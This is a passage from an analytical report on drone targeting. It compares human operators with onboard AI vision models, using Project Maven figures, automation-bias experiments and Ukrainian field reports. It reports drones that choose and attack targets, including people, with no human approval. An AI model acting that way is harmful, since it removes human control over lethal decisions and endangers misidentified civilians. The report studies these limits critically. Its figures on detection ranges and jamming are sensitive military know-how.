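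The networks that Dodge and Karam tested are about a decade old, so the size of the gap they found between people and networks is a poor guide to current systems. Later vision-language models lost little accuracy on average on the damaged images in REOBench, but that test had no human participants. In Kempten, a much newer detector trained on suitable images still performed worse than beginners at finding tiny, low-contrast targets.

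### Project Maven's figures

The most widely quoted comparison comes from the US military's Project Maven, which began in 2017 as an effort to find objects in drone video. It grew into the Maven Smart System, which combines drone video, satellite images, radar and other intelligence. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%.

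Other accounts of the Bloomberg report describe the test differently. According to Nordot, a news site, soldiers and software tried to identify a tank in various types of imagery, and the software's accuracy fell to 30% in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* refers to objects in general, not specifically a tank, and says that the analysts worked with the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army unit that used Maven in live-fire exercises. It adds that the training images came largely from deserts, which would help explain the software's trouble with snow.

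At least part of the test most likely involved tanks, in several kinds of image, and the software was most likely not running on a drone. Neither Air Force Times nor *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* gives the date of the test, the number of images, the time allowed or the number of false alarms. The figures became public in 2024, but the test may be older.

These accounts also omit the analysts' score in snow, which hides tanks from people too. The analysts' 84% comes from ordinary conditions, so it can be compared with the software's 60% but not with its 30% in snow.

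Maven's accuracy has varied widely with the task and the place. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives an accuracy of about 80% for people, vehicles and buildings in video from a small reconnaissance drone, a week after combat trials began in 2017. Telling a person from a building is easier than identifying a tank, so lower figures from later years don't show that the software got worse. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of a book on Maven by the journalist Katrina Manson, reports success rates of 70% in Afghanistan and 30% in the Philippines, where people appeared against green jungle instead of dusty ground. As in the Air Force test of 2021, unfamiliar images sharply reduced accuracy.

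Two incidents from the book favour the software. Just before a planned drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected the shepherd in less than one second. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) recounts a live raid in which an early Maven algorithm spotted someone hiding in the bushes whom every human screener had missed. At that stage, however, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong.

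Such cases show that people watching video miss things that matter, as laboratory tests of vigilance would predict. They are less useful for judging the software, because a program that marks many harmless objects will also mark the shepherd early, and people don't retell the false detections. Long after Maven went into use in Ukraine, it still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre, according to *Point, click, destroy*. At that rate, a search of 100 square kilometres would produce 1,000 false alarms, and an analyst who spent five seconds on each would need almost an hour and a half to dismiss them.

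More recent statements about Maven and similar systems give different impressions of how mature the technology is. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) leads much of Maven's work on imagery. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists improving its models "to meet or exceed human" performance among the objectives Maven has helped military commands with, which leaves open whether the models already do so. *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), from the American think tank SCSP, argues that computer vision is mature and that slow adoption is now the problem. However, it is referring to detecting changes over wide areas and keeping track of objects. Software that does these well enough to show an analyst where to look can still be unfit to decide what is a target.

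The most relevant report on onboard models, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), discusses an attempt to adapt Maven's algorithms for drones that would have to find Chinese warships on their own. The algorithms could sometimes recognize a Chinese destroyer, but Manson says that automatic target recognition on these drones had not been successful. This was partly because engineers struggled to fit the software to many kinds of drone, the algorithms arrived late, and some companies preferred their own. The failure therefore doesn't measure the algorithms' accuracy, and the report gives no human score for comparison.

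### What a fair comparison would need

A fair test would compare people and models at the same rate of false alarms. Suppose a video contains 100 real targets. The operator finds 80 of them and raises 10 false alarms, while the model finds 90 and raises 200. If λ is again the number of false alarms one would accept to avoid one miss, the operator's errors add up to 20λ + 10 and the model's to 10λ + 200. The model is the better choice only if λ is above 19, which might suit a rescue team but not someone choosing what to attack. If the model's threshold is raised until it also makes 10 false alarms, the two can be ranked by how many targets they find, and the ranking doesn't depend on λ.

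The operator and the model would also need the same deadline. The model should be allowed to use that time to examine more frames or to process one frame in full-resolution pieces, because it gains nothing from a longer look at the same picture. In ten seconds, the onboard detector that Xu tested would process 45 frames. The operator's time should start when the target enters the camera's view, so that it includes any delay on the link. Tests without a time limit favour people, and Kempten's ten seconds per picture may be more than an operator watching live video would have.

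Finally, the operator and the model should each work from the images they would have in actual use. The operator should watch the transmitted video, and the model should receive the camera's original frames, shrunk if the drone's processor requires it.

| Comparison | Same pictures | False alarms compared | Same deadline | Picture each would really have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in thermal images (2026) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
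| Camouflaged soldiers (2025) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Distant towers (2024) | No | No | No | No |
| Distorted dog photographs (2017) | Yes | Does not apply | No | No |
| Infrared ground targets (2005) | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Project Maven (published 2024) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

None of the five studies gave people compressed video and the model the original, and Maven's published figures don't show that its testers did so. Over a poor radio link, however, an operator sees worse video than the onboard model does. The people in Kempten beat the detector on images that no one had compressed for the test to fit a low-bandwidth link. Encoders lose details such as a person ten pixels tall early, so the people's lead would probably shrink as the bitrate fell and might disappear. None of the five studies tested both people and a model in battlefield smoke, either.

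The most useful result would be the bitrate at which the model starts to outperform the operator, measured separately for each task. That bitrate would probably be higher for finding small warm shapes than for finding a large vehicle in the open. If the model wasn't trained on the vehicles it has to identify, it may not outperform the operator at identification at any usable bitrate.

Researchers could use existing equipment to compare an onboard model with human operators by recording the original frames on the drone while it transmits video over a deliberately restricted link. They should also test a third group, operators who receive a few sharp still images over the same link. Otherwise, the model might score higher only because the operators had a needlessly bad picture.

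## Experiments on operators who confirm a model's suggestions

People and vision models make different mistakes, so a common compromise has the model propose a target and an operator confirm or reject it. This is a safeguard only if the operator can tell wrong proposals from right ones. The main worry is *automation bias*, a person's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when better evidence contradicts it.

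### What a confirmation adds

Suppose an onboard model proposes 100 targets and is right about 80 of them. Let *a* be the share of right proposals that the operator accepts, and *b* the share of wrong ones. Then

odds that an accepted target is right = (80/20) × *a*/*b*.

If 80 of a model's 100 proposals are right, an operator with a clear picture might accept 95% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. That is 76 right and 2 wrong, so 97% of the accepted targets are right. With a smeared picture, the operator might accept 90% of the right proposals and 60% of the wrong ones. That is 72 right and 12 wrong, so 86% are right. An operator who can make out nothing accepts right and wrong proposals at the same rate, so 80% of the accepted targets are right, the same as with no operator. Rejecting half the proposals at random would halve the number of strikes without making any strike more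 likely to be right.

A bad link therefore weakens the operator's check even if the model still has a good picture. The check also weakens when the same thing misleads both the operator and the model, such as a lorry carrying pipes that looks like a rocket launcher, and a clear picture may not help then.

Deferring to the model can be sensible. Suppose there are two equally likely answers, the operator is right 60% of the time, the model is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the model is right about 73% of the time, so an operator who wants to be right as often as possible should always follow it. The operator's approval then adds no information about whether the model is right. A rule that stopped the strike whenever they disagreed would make use of the operator's judgement. The two would agree in 56% of cases and be right in about 86% of those,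 but only if the operator judged the video without being influenced by the model.

### Two simulated drone-strike experiments

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how easily a machine's recommendations sway people who are identifying targets. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight grey aerial pictures of buildings for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for either enemy fighters or civilian allies. They then saw one of the pictures again without its symbol, and had to say which symbol it had carried and how confident they were.

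A robot then gave its opinion, agreeing with half of the participant's answers and disagreeing with the other half, regardless of which were right. The participant answered again, then chose whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, and participants weren't told during the task whether their answers were correct.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students | 423 US adults online |
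| First answers correct | 72% | 65% |
| Changed their answer after the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Went against their first answer when deciding whether to fire, after the robot disagreed | 62% | 67% |
| Final answers correct after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |
| Kept their answer after the robot agreed | 99% | 98% |

In trials where the robot disagreed with people's answers, their accuracy fell by 18 percentage points in the first experiment and 24 in the second. Across all trials the loss was about half as large, because people almost always kept their answers when the robot agreed.

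The robot's agreement was no evidence that an answer was right, but it raised people's confidence by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. People who changed their answers when the robot disagreed had started out less confident (about 50) than people who kept theirs (about 66). They also rated the robot's ability at the task well above their own. The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-sized humanoid in the room had no more influence than a projected one, and in the second experiment people still changed 65% of the answers disputed by a plain machine that showed its judgments in a text box.

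In both experiments, people were less willing to reverse a judgement that the target was a civilian ally than a judgement that it was an enemy. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may resist bad advice to harm more than bad advice to hold back. This reluctance would offer some protection if a model proposed an attack on people the operator had judged to be civilians. However, participants still sometimes reversed their judgement that a target was a civilian, and the reluctance offers no protection when the operator hasn't formed their own view.

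The task tested memory for a symbol more than eyesight. The picture that came back contained no clue to the answer, so a participant who doubted the robot had nothing to check. The experiment therefore poorly represents normal target identification, and Holbrook and colleagues say that it does not resemble real military procedures. The experiment is closer to the case of an operator who glimpsed a vehicle just before the link failed and must confirm or reject the model's suggestion from memory.

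The stakes were also simulated. Participants saw pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike, and they reported taking the task seriously. But nobody could die, and no commander was waiting for an answer. The experiments can't show whether real stakes would make operators more careful or whether the stress would make them rely on the machine more.

### Friend or enemy aircraft

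People deferred to suggestions less often in a larger experiment that let them compare the picture with a guide. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to use an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, each person saw ten aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds each, with features partly or completely hidden. In most rounds, an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" then offered advice that was right or wrong at random, and the person could switch answers.

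Participants switched their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Random advice on a question with two possible answers contradicts the participant about half the time. If hardly anyone switched after the advice agreed with them, participants switched in a little under half of the disagreements. This is a high rate for random advice, but most participants had little ability of their own to rely on. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, where guessing would give 2.5.

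The differences between people and between rounds fit the idea that people defer to the AI more when the evidence is weak. People with no correct practice answers switched after more than 25% of the AI's suggestions, compared with 18% for people with a perfect practice score. Switching was also about 3.5 percentage points more common in the harder rounds. This second result is less certain because the harder rounds always came last, so people may have switched more because they were tired.

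Knowing a little about AI seemed to make people more open to its advice. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. A switch can correct a mistake or cause one, so these figures don't show how often the advice did harm.

### Whether soldiers would do the same

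In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. The cadets switched answers in 14% of the rounds with advice, and the comparison group did so in 23%.

In the easier rounds, a careful viewer could check the AI's advice against the picture. When that advice was wrong, cadets switched to it about 8% of the time and the comparison group about 18%. These estimates adjust for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge of and trust in AI. Kahn and colleagues also give lower figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, but the totals used to calculate them seem to include rounds in which the advice was right.

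Both groups reportedly rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. This figure probably overstates people's distrust, because it seems to include rounds in which the person had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

Military training may explain the cadets' advantage, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. The cadets took the test in 2025 and the others in 2022, before most people had used an AI chatbot. The cadets were also much better at the task itself, getting 77% correct during practice, compared with 52% for the others.

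This analysis left out the harder rounds, which is the more important limit for poor video. In those rounds, one of the three identifying features was completely hidden, so nobody could check the advice by eye. The good result for cadets therefore applies to people who can still see enough to disagree with the advice.

Other research suggests that experiments on civilian volunteers may overstate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake. In all four studies without the bias, experts did tasks that matched their own work, and three other studies of experts doing such tasks found only weak signs of it. Serving drone operators may resist bad advice better than students do, provided that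 the video shows enough detail for them to use their expertise.

### How unreliable an aid can be

An operator's trust also depends on the mistakes an aid has already made. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) had 39 student pilots fly a simulated drone, search the ground for small camouflaged targets and watch gauges for system failures. Three of the four groups had an alarm for these failures. One alarm was always right, and the other two were 60% reliable. Over ten failures, one of the unreliable alarms gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while the other gave one false alarm and missed three failures.

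| Alarm | Failures noticed when busy | Time to respond when busy | Small targets found when not busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 11.5 s | 89% |
| Always right | 100% | 4.8 s | 82% |
| 60% reliable, mostly false alarms | 42% | 23.3 s | 75% |
| 60% reliable, mostly misses | 58% | 14.8 s | 61% |

Busy pilots noticed far fewer failures with an alarm that often sounded falsely, or one that often stayed silent, than with no alarm. Eye tracking helps explain this. Pilots who had heard many false alarms took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alarm, compared with about 4 seconds in the other two alarm groups. Pilots whose alarm often stayed silent looked at the gauges more and at the ground less. They also found fewer targets, possibly because of this, but with about ten pilots per group, the difference in targets found could be due to chance.

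Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, found the same pattern in two further drone simulations, with 32 and 24 participants. When aids were unreliable, false alarms were associated with worse performance on the task the aid supported, and misses with worse performance on the operator's other tasks. Operators may therefore learn to ignore a model that marks too many harmless trucks, and may have to keep searching the whole picture if the model overlooks trucks.

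Wickens and colleagues estimate that an aid stops being useful below about 70% reliability. The 60% reported for Project Maven would be too low by that standard, although researchers don't all measure reliability in the same way. The 70% figure comes from research on alarms and similar aids. The aid in this simulator monitored gauges, which an unaided pilot could read almost perfectly.

An aid may not need to be as reliable to help when the operator's own task is harder. Wickens, Dixon and Johnson (2006), in *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, tested an aid that looked for military targets alongside the operator of a simulated drone. The targets were very difficult to detect, and even an aid that was 60% reliable improved performance. However, telling operators to pay attention to an aid that gave many false alarms worsened the joint performance of operator and aid. Bartlett and McCarley,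 in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, compared aids of 60%, 85% and 96% reliability on a simpler task and found a benefit from the 85% and 96% aids.

Researchers also disagree about whether false alarms or misses do more damage. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* reports that an aid with four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on a second task, and argues that misses are more harmful. This may not hold for an armed drone, because an operator who confirms a false alarm may kill someone.

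### Errors that outlast the model

An operator may have to take over when a model fails or commanders withdraw it. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, found that people can keep making a model's mistakes after they stop using it. Participants saw squares of dark and light cells, which they took to be tissue samples, and diagnosed a fictitious disease by deciding which colour was more common. A supposed AI correctly diagnosed most samples but always misdiagnosed those with 40% dark cells and 60% light cells.

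The samples were easy to judge. In the third experiment, people who started alone misjudged only 7% of the 40/60 samples, but 37% once the AI's advice appeared. People who started with the advice also misjudged 37%, and they still misjudged 33% after it stopped. In the second experiment, the error rate fell from 35% to 18% after the advice stopped, but people who had never had the AI misjudged only 5%.

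Most participants in the third experiment (81%) had noticed that the AI made mistakes, but this was not enough to prevent the bias. Participants also showed the bias on samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the AI had never labelled. If a drone's model always mistook one type of farm vehicle for a missile launcher, its operators might keep making that mistake after an update had fixed the model, and might extend it to similar vehicles.

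### Making the operator's judgement more independent

Supporters of the compromise can reply that a better interface would restore some of the operator's independence. The simplest change is to send a sharp still crop of the proposed target, which a low-bandwidth link can often carry. None of these experiments compared operators with and without such a crop, so the evidence is indirect. Cadets mostly resisted wrong advice when they could see the relevant features, which supports the idea. But many participants in Vicente and Matute's experiments followed the AI's label even with a clear picture beside it, so giving operators a crop to check doesn't ensure that they will look carefully.

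Having the operator judge first encourages that careful look. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues asked people to judge from witness statements whether defendants were guilty, and showed them an AI's assessment before or after they made their own. Wrong assessments reduced accuracy, particularly when people saw them first. Agudo and colleagues also describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on choosing ingredients for healthier meals. People who gave their own answer first did better when the AI was wrong, though it still influenced them somewhat.

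Research on medical images suggests that when and how a machine prompts people also matters. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people missed fewer cancers when they used the software's marks to confirm a search than when the marks appeared automatically, and false alarms did not increase. With automatic marks, people relied too heavily on the marked places. The same could happen to an operator who only reviews a drone's proposals.

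Having operators judge first is not enough to stop them from deferring to the model. Holbrook and colleagues' participants always gave their own answer before hearing the robot's, yet they switched to the robot's answer in most disagreements. The operator's first answer protects people on the ground only if it has some effect, for example if the system records it and a disagreement stops the strike or brings in a second observer. The operator should then see the crop without the model's label before answering, so that the label can't influence the first answer.

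A third remedy is to tell the operator how certain the model is. The cadets made some use of such information. They switched nearly twice as often for an adviser with "extensive testing and training" as for one still being tested. The comparison group hardly distinguished between the two advisers.

Detailed scores from an aid have helped people less than they could have. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* compared several ways of presenting an aid's judgement, including confidence ratings, likelihood ratios and words. The aid improved people's performance in every format, but they still fell far short of what they could have achieved with it. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, an aid gave an answer and a confidence estimate. It would be right about 93% of the time if both answers were equally common, yet people made much less use of it than people working in pairs made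 of each other's judgements.

People can thus give too little weight to a good aid as well as too much to a bad one, and may be using a rule that takes little account of the aid's quality. In a study by Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, 89 people estimated the proportions of two colours in a pattern and then saw a machine's estimate. Most often, they moved part of the way towards it, by about the same fraction whether it was close to their own estimate or far away. An operator can't average "strike" and "don't strike", but may be equally slow to treat a very different answer as a warning.

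Making a detection aid more transparent can worsen people's decisions. *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search* found that people raised more false alarms with a more transparent aid when it was 33% or 66% accurate, but not when it was 83% accurate. Smoke or an unfamiliar vehicle can also make a drone model's confidence score too high, and an operator who trusts that score may accept more wrong targets than one who never saw it.

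## Reports from systems used in Ukraine

Laboratory experiments leave out most of what spoils video in war. In Ukraine, both sides jam each other's drones, hide their vehicles and set out decoys. Ukrainian crews say that onboard software has made their strikes far more successful, which is the strongest practical argument for onboard vision. But this evidence is mostly about whether a drone reached its target, and field reports contain very little about whether the target was the right one.

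### What the strike success rate counts

In March 2025, CSIS reported that autonomous navigation had raised the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. The figures come from interviews in which people from several military organisations and companies agreed on them. CSIS does not say how many flights they cover. A strike seems to count as a success if the drone hits within a "reasonable radius", so hitting any part of a tank would count.

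The software behind these figures mostly locks on to targets that the operator has already confirmed by eye. CSIS attributes the failures of hand-steered drones to pilot error, video delay, jamming, hills and buildings that block the radio signal, and moving targets, but does not list wrong identification. Portable jammers typically protect a valuable vehicle out to 200 or 300 metres, so a drone that locks on from farther away can finish its attack after the operator has lost the picture. The rise in success therefore comes largely from strikes that would otherwise have failed because of a lost link or a clumsy approach.

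The chance of hitting the right target is a product of three probabilities:

*P*(right target hit) = *P*(found) × *P*(correctly identified, once found) × *P*(reached, once chosen).

CSIS's figures mainly concern how often drones reach the vehicle the crew chose. Suppose crews choose the wrong vehicle in 10% of attacks, and better guidance raises the share of drones that reach the chosen vehicle from 15% to 75%. Out of 100 attacks, hits on the right vehicles rise from 13.5 to 67.5, and hits on the wrong ones from 1.5 to 7.5. Crews may respond by launching fewer drones, since CSIS reports that one or two can now do the work of eight or nine, but one hit in ten would still be on the wrong vehicle.

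The improvement also depends on the pilot. CSIS gives a success rate of 30–50% for highly skilled pilots steering by hand, so guidance may only double their success but increase a beginner's several times over. Differences in targets may also explain part of the improvement. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it contracted for that year. Crews probably saved these scarce drones for large, valuable targets, which are easier to hit.

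It is also unclear which flights CSIS's interviewees counted. A Ukrainian manufacturer quoted by the Institute for the Study of War said in May 2025 that crews struggled to get quadcopters with machine vision within range of a target. If a crew launches 100 drones, 60 get close enough to lock on, and 45 hit, the success rate is 75% of lock-ons but 45% of launches. A company selling the guidance software has an incentive to quote the higher figure.

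### A test with one vehicle

A government test gives some independent support for the guidance figures. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* describes the first large test of its kind, in which seven companies flew their drones under a single scenario. (Brave1 is a state body that supports defence technology.) Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, pick up a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Six of the seven companies passed by hitting the vehicle in at least two of three attempts.

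A drone that hits with probability *p* passes with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³. That is 50% for a drone that hits half the time, 78% for one that hits 70% of the time and 90% for one that hits 80% of the time. Among seven companies, three or four passes would be expected at the lowest hit rate and between five and seven at the two higher rates. The result therefore fits CSIS's range, but it is weak evidence about any one company, because even a drone that usually misses can hit twice by chance.

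The ministry mentions no decoys, civilian vehicles, smoke or jamming in the test. With only one vehicle to attack, a drone could miss it but could hardly choose the wrong target, so the test doesn't measure false alarms.

The ministry also reports that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the beginning of the year, but it does not give the totals or the number of failed attempts. The increase could come entirely from using more drones, so it does not show that the guidance got better.

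### Recognizing a target from farther away

CSIS's second widely quoted figure is the distance at which onboard software recognizes targets, which it said had grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. But two months later, the manufacturer quoted by the Institute for the Study of War called the technology "raw" and said the cameras on small attack drones could not recognize targets at 500 metres.

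Different cameras and different meanings of "recognize" could each explain much of this disagreement. The table is for a hypothetical camera with a 60-degree field of view that records frames 1,280 pixels wide. It shows how many pixels a 6-metre truck would cover when seen from the side, and the most demanding task that half of human observers could then do in clear air, according to Johnson's criteria.

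| Distance | Pixels across the truck | Most demanding task |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 22 | Identification |
| 500 m | 13 | Identification, barely |
| 1 km | 7 | Detection |
| 2 km | 3 | Detection |

A narrower field of view would give longer distances, and a network may not need the same number of pixels as a person. Still, a claimed range of 2 kilometres for a small drone with a wide-angle camera more likely refers to detecting a vehicle than to identifying its type.

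The classes a model has learned also limit what it can identify. CSIS describes ZIR, a Ukrainian product meant to detect and lock onto a target from 1 kilometre away. Its classes include infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery and tanks. None of these distinguishes friendly from enemy forces, so even if the label were correct, someone else would still have to confirm the target.

When the operator chooses the target, locking on from farther away lets the drone avoid more of the jamming, but the operator also has to confirm the target from farther away. If operators identify a vehicle correctly 80% of the time at 300 metres, the TTP equation gives a success rate of about 30% at 1 kilometre with the same camera, because they have only 30% as many resolved cycles. Enlarging part of the picture makes the vehicle easier to look at but adds no detail. If the link fails after lock-on,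 nobody can call off the attack, even if the vehicle turns out to be an ambulance.

### Camouflage, weather and towns

CSIS is inconsistent about whether AI software can handle camouflage. It says in its summary that the software counters decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, but its list of unsolved problems includes inflatable tanks, fake artillery and camouflage that confuse both algorithms and operators. It gives no test results for either statement. Both could be true of different targets, since a model may detect targets under a type of netting it was trained on and miss them under a new one. CSIS does say that developers have to keep retraining their models as the enemy changes its methods.

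The most specific field estimate is much less favourable. Ihor Matviyuk directs Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that makes partly autonomous drones and uses them at the front. In an early 2026 interview published by Air Force Times, he said that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets", because they are camouflaged. He thought it would work better in a large offensive, where vehicles are in the open.

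Matviyuk's estimate is informal, and he gave no counts. But he sells such systems and has little reason to understate their performance, so his admission is more believable than most manufacturers' claims. "Less than half" reflects missed targets, but it does not measure how often the software marked harmless objects or how many of the same targets an operator would have found. The true share found by the software may also be lower than he thinks, because his estimate would leave out targets hidden so well that neither people nor software ever found them.

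His estimate and CSIS's success rate are compatible because they describe different steps. If software finds 45% of targets and guidance completes 75% of the attacks on them, the drones hit about 34% of the targets, even if the software never picks a wrong one. The 34% is only an illustration, since the two rates come from different systems. But the 70–80% success rate is for targets that people have chosen, so it cannot be applied to a drone that has to find its own.

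CSIS also reports that fog, rain, snow and darkness can significantly reduce the effectiveness of ordinary and infrared cameras, and that the dense towns of eastern Ukraine often confuse sensors, algorithms and well-trained operators. It gives no error rates for these conditions. Most of them degrade the onboard model's input as well as the operator's video. The evidence from Ukraine therefore favors onboard vision most strongly in clear air under heavy jamming, and much less in fog, where a drone that keeps flying after losing its link may not capture a usable image.

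### How Ukrainian crews get around the poor picture

An attack drone's operator often relies on more than that drone's video. CSIS describes operations in which reconnaissance drones identify and follow targets while smaller drones strike them. The reconnaissance drone can stay farther from the target's jammers and watch for longer, so the attack crew may already know what the blurred shape on their screen is.

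Long-range attacks rely even more on work done before the flight. An operator of the Lyutyi, a drone that Ukraine uses against Russian oil refineries, told CSIS that he usually receives a 15-to-20-page plan for each mission, with satellite images and a minute-by-minute schedule. Analysts identify the target before take-off. A refinery does not move, so a poor picture on arrival matters less than it would for a truck.

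Both armies also use fibre-optic drones, which improve the operator's picture without giving the software more authority. These drones trail a thin cable that carries the video and controls and is unaffected by jamming. The Institute for the Study of War reports that Russia and Ukraine turned to them in 2024 and early 2025 partly because machine vision was not working well enough. A Ukrainian company commander said in 2025 that his side was concentrating its efforts on fibre-optic drones. The cable does not help with smoke or camouflage, but it weakens the argument that jamming forces an army to let the drone decide.

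The Institute concluded in June 2025 that drones with machine vision could not distinguish targets on their own. It also concluded that neither side was using AI drones at scale, but that finding is now out of date.

### What had changed by late 2026

Onboard guidance has become common. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says its forces use more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems to strike targets. According to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), dozens of Ukrainian units use a drone from The Fourth Law, one of the country's leading makers of such systems. The drone's software takes control for the last 500 metres.

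NPR watched a test in a field outside Kyiv in which an employee drove an old car along an otherwise quiet dirt road. The pilot selected the car on his monitor, saw a red flash that meant the drone had locked on, and let go of the controls. The drone then flew itself to the car. The company's network has learned from hours of combat footage to recognize vehicles, tanks and flying objects, but the head of the test team said that humans select the target.

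In early 2025, The Fourth Law told CSIS that it was testing software to find targets automatically, a step towards drones that would only need to be launched and given a point on the map. Its founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told NPR that this kind of technology can both choose a target and fly to it. He also said that AI "can make you 10,000 times more effective", which is best read as salesmanship. NPR reports no figures for how often the software recognizes a target correctly.

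LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) reports that Ukraine's Khartiia brigade uses "Bumblebee" drones from a company owned by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The software helps the drone tell a particular target from others, lock onto it and hit it, and the drone can work with or without a pilot, including under jamming. The article's description doesn't specify who chooses the target when there is no pilot. The Institute for the Study of War reported in 2025 that Russia was testing drones that need no operator's approval for the final strike, with 30 to 50 launches a day in groups of two to six. Ukrainian investigators believe that a Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 had selected its own target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026).

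Ukrainian officials and soldiers still describe the decision to attack as a human one. УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (September 2026) also reports that AI cannot yet fully replace the operator. NPR reports that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027. His warning is a forecast and does not show that AI already identifies targets well.

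Users report that the software detects things they don't see. Мартищенко's *«Знайшов – уразив»* (2026), a Radio Svoboda report, quotes an enthusiastic speaker who says the AI can spot, from a kilometre away, a target that "you" might not even see. This is plausible because the onboard model works from a sharper picture than the operator's. But, as with Project Maven, people are less likely to talk about false alarms than successes.

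### Trucks on the road to Crimea

Army Recognition's *Ukraine's new AI-powered drone campaign across Crimea could collapse Russia's Southern Front* (2026) describes Ukrainian attacks on Russian fuel tankers, ammunition trucks and transport vehicles in the occupied south, well behind the front-line units. The AI it describes helps planners find gaps in air defences and route the drones, which is a different task from choosing which vehicle to hit. The campaign would be a more demanding test of onboard computer vision if the drones were choosing targets themselves.

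A truck on an open road is easier to find than a camouflaged gun, so software should detect more of these targets than Matviyuk's "less than half". Identification may be harder, because a military fuel tanker can look identical to one supplying a civilian petrol station. Software with a high detection rate on such a road could therefore still select many wrong targets. Ukraine had not published early results from its offensive against Crimea about two weeks after it began in late June, according to PBS's *Ukraine's drone chief says push to cripple Russia in Crimea*. Even a full list of destroyed vehicles would not show whether the targets were correctly identified unless someone had established whose they were.

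### New training footage

Developers now have far more suitable images to train on. Hale (2026) reports in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage'* that the American company Enabled Intelligence will use 500,000 hours of drone video from the war to train AI models. The footage is already labelled and covers varied weather and terrain, according to Сизов (2026) in *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник*. Liezenga and colleagues' tests showed that detectors do badly without military images, so training on this footage could improve recognition considerably.

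The number of hours of footage overstates its variety, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and a drone may circle one village all afternoon. If everyone who watched the video missed a hidden gun, it will be labelled as empty woodland in the training set, and the model will learn to classify it that way. If the footage was recorded from the operators' radio link, it also contains compression damage, so a model trained on it would still need testing on the camera's original frames.

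### The "Terminator mode" test

In June 2026, the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told *New Scientist* about a test around two years earlier in which drones attacked people without a human choosing the targets. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) retells the interview. Ten quadcopters flew to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode", then searched for targets and attacked them. They had no radio link and sent back no video. Operators later flew ordinary drones over the area and concluded that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

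Kokhanovskyy was not at the test. According to Glavnoe's *No operator and no communication*, he said that a military unit had run it. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test. Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial interest in the subject. He is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs people only at the last step, and he wants Ukraine to relax its rules against fully autonomous targeting.

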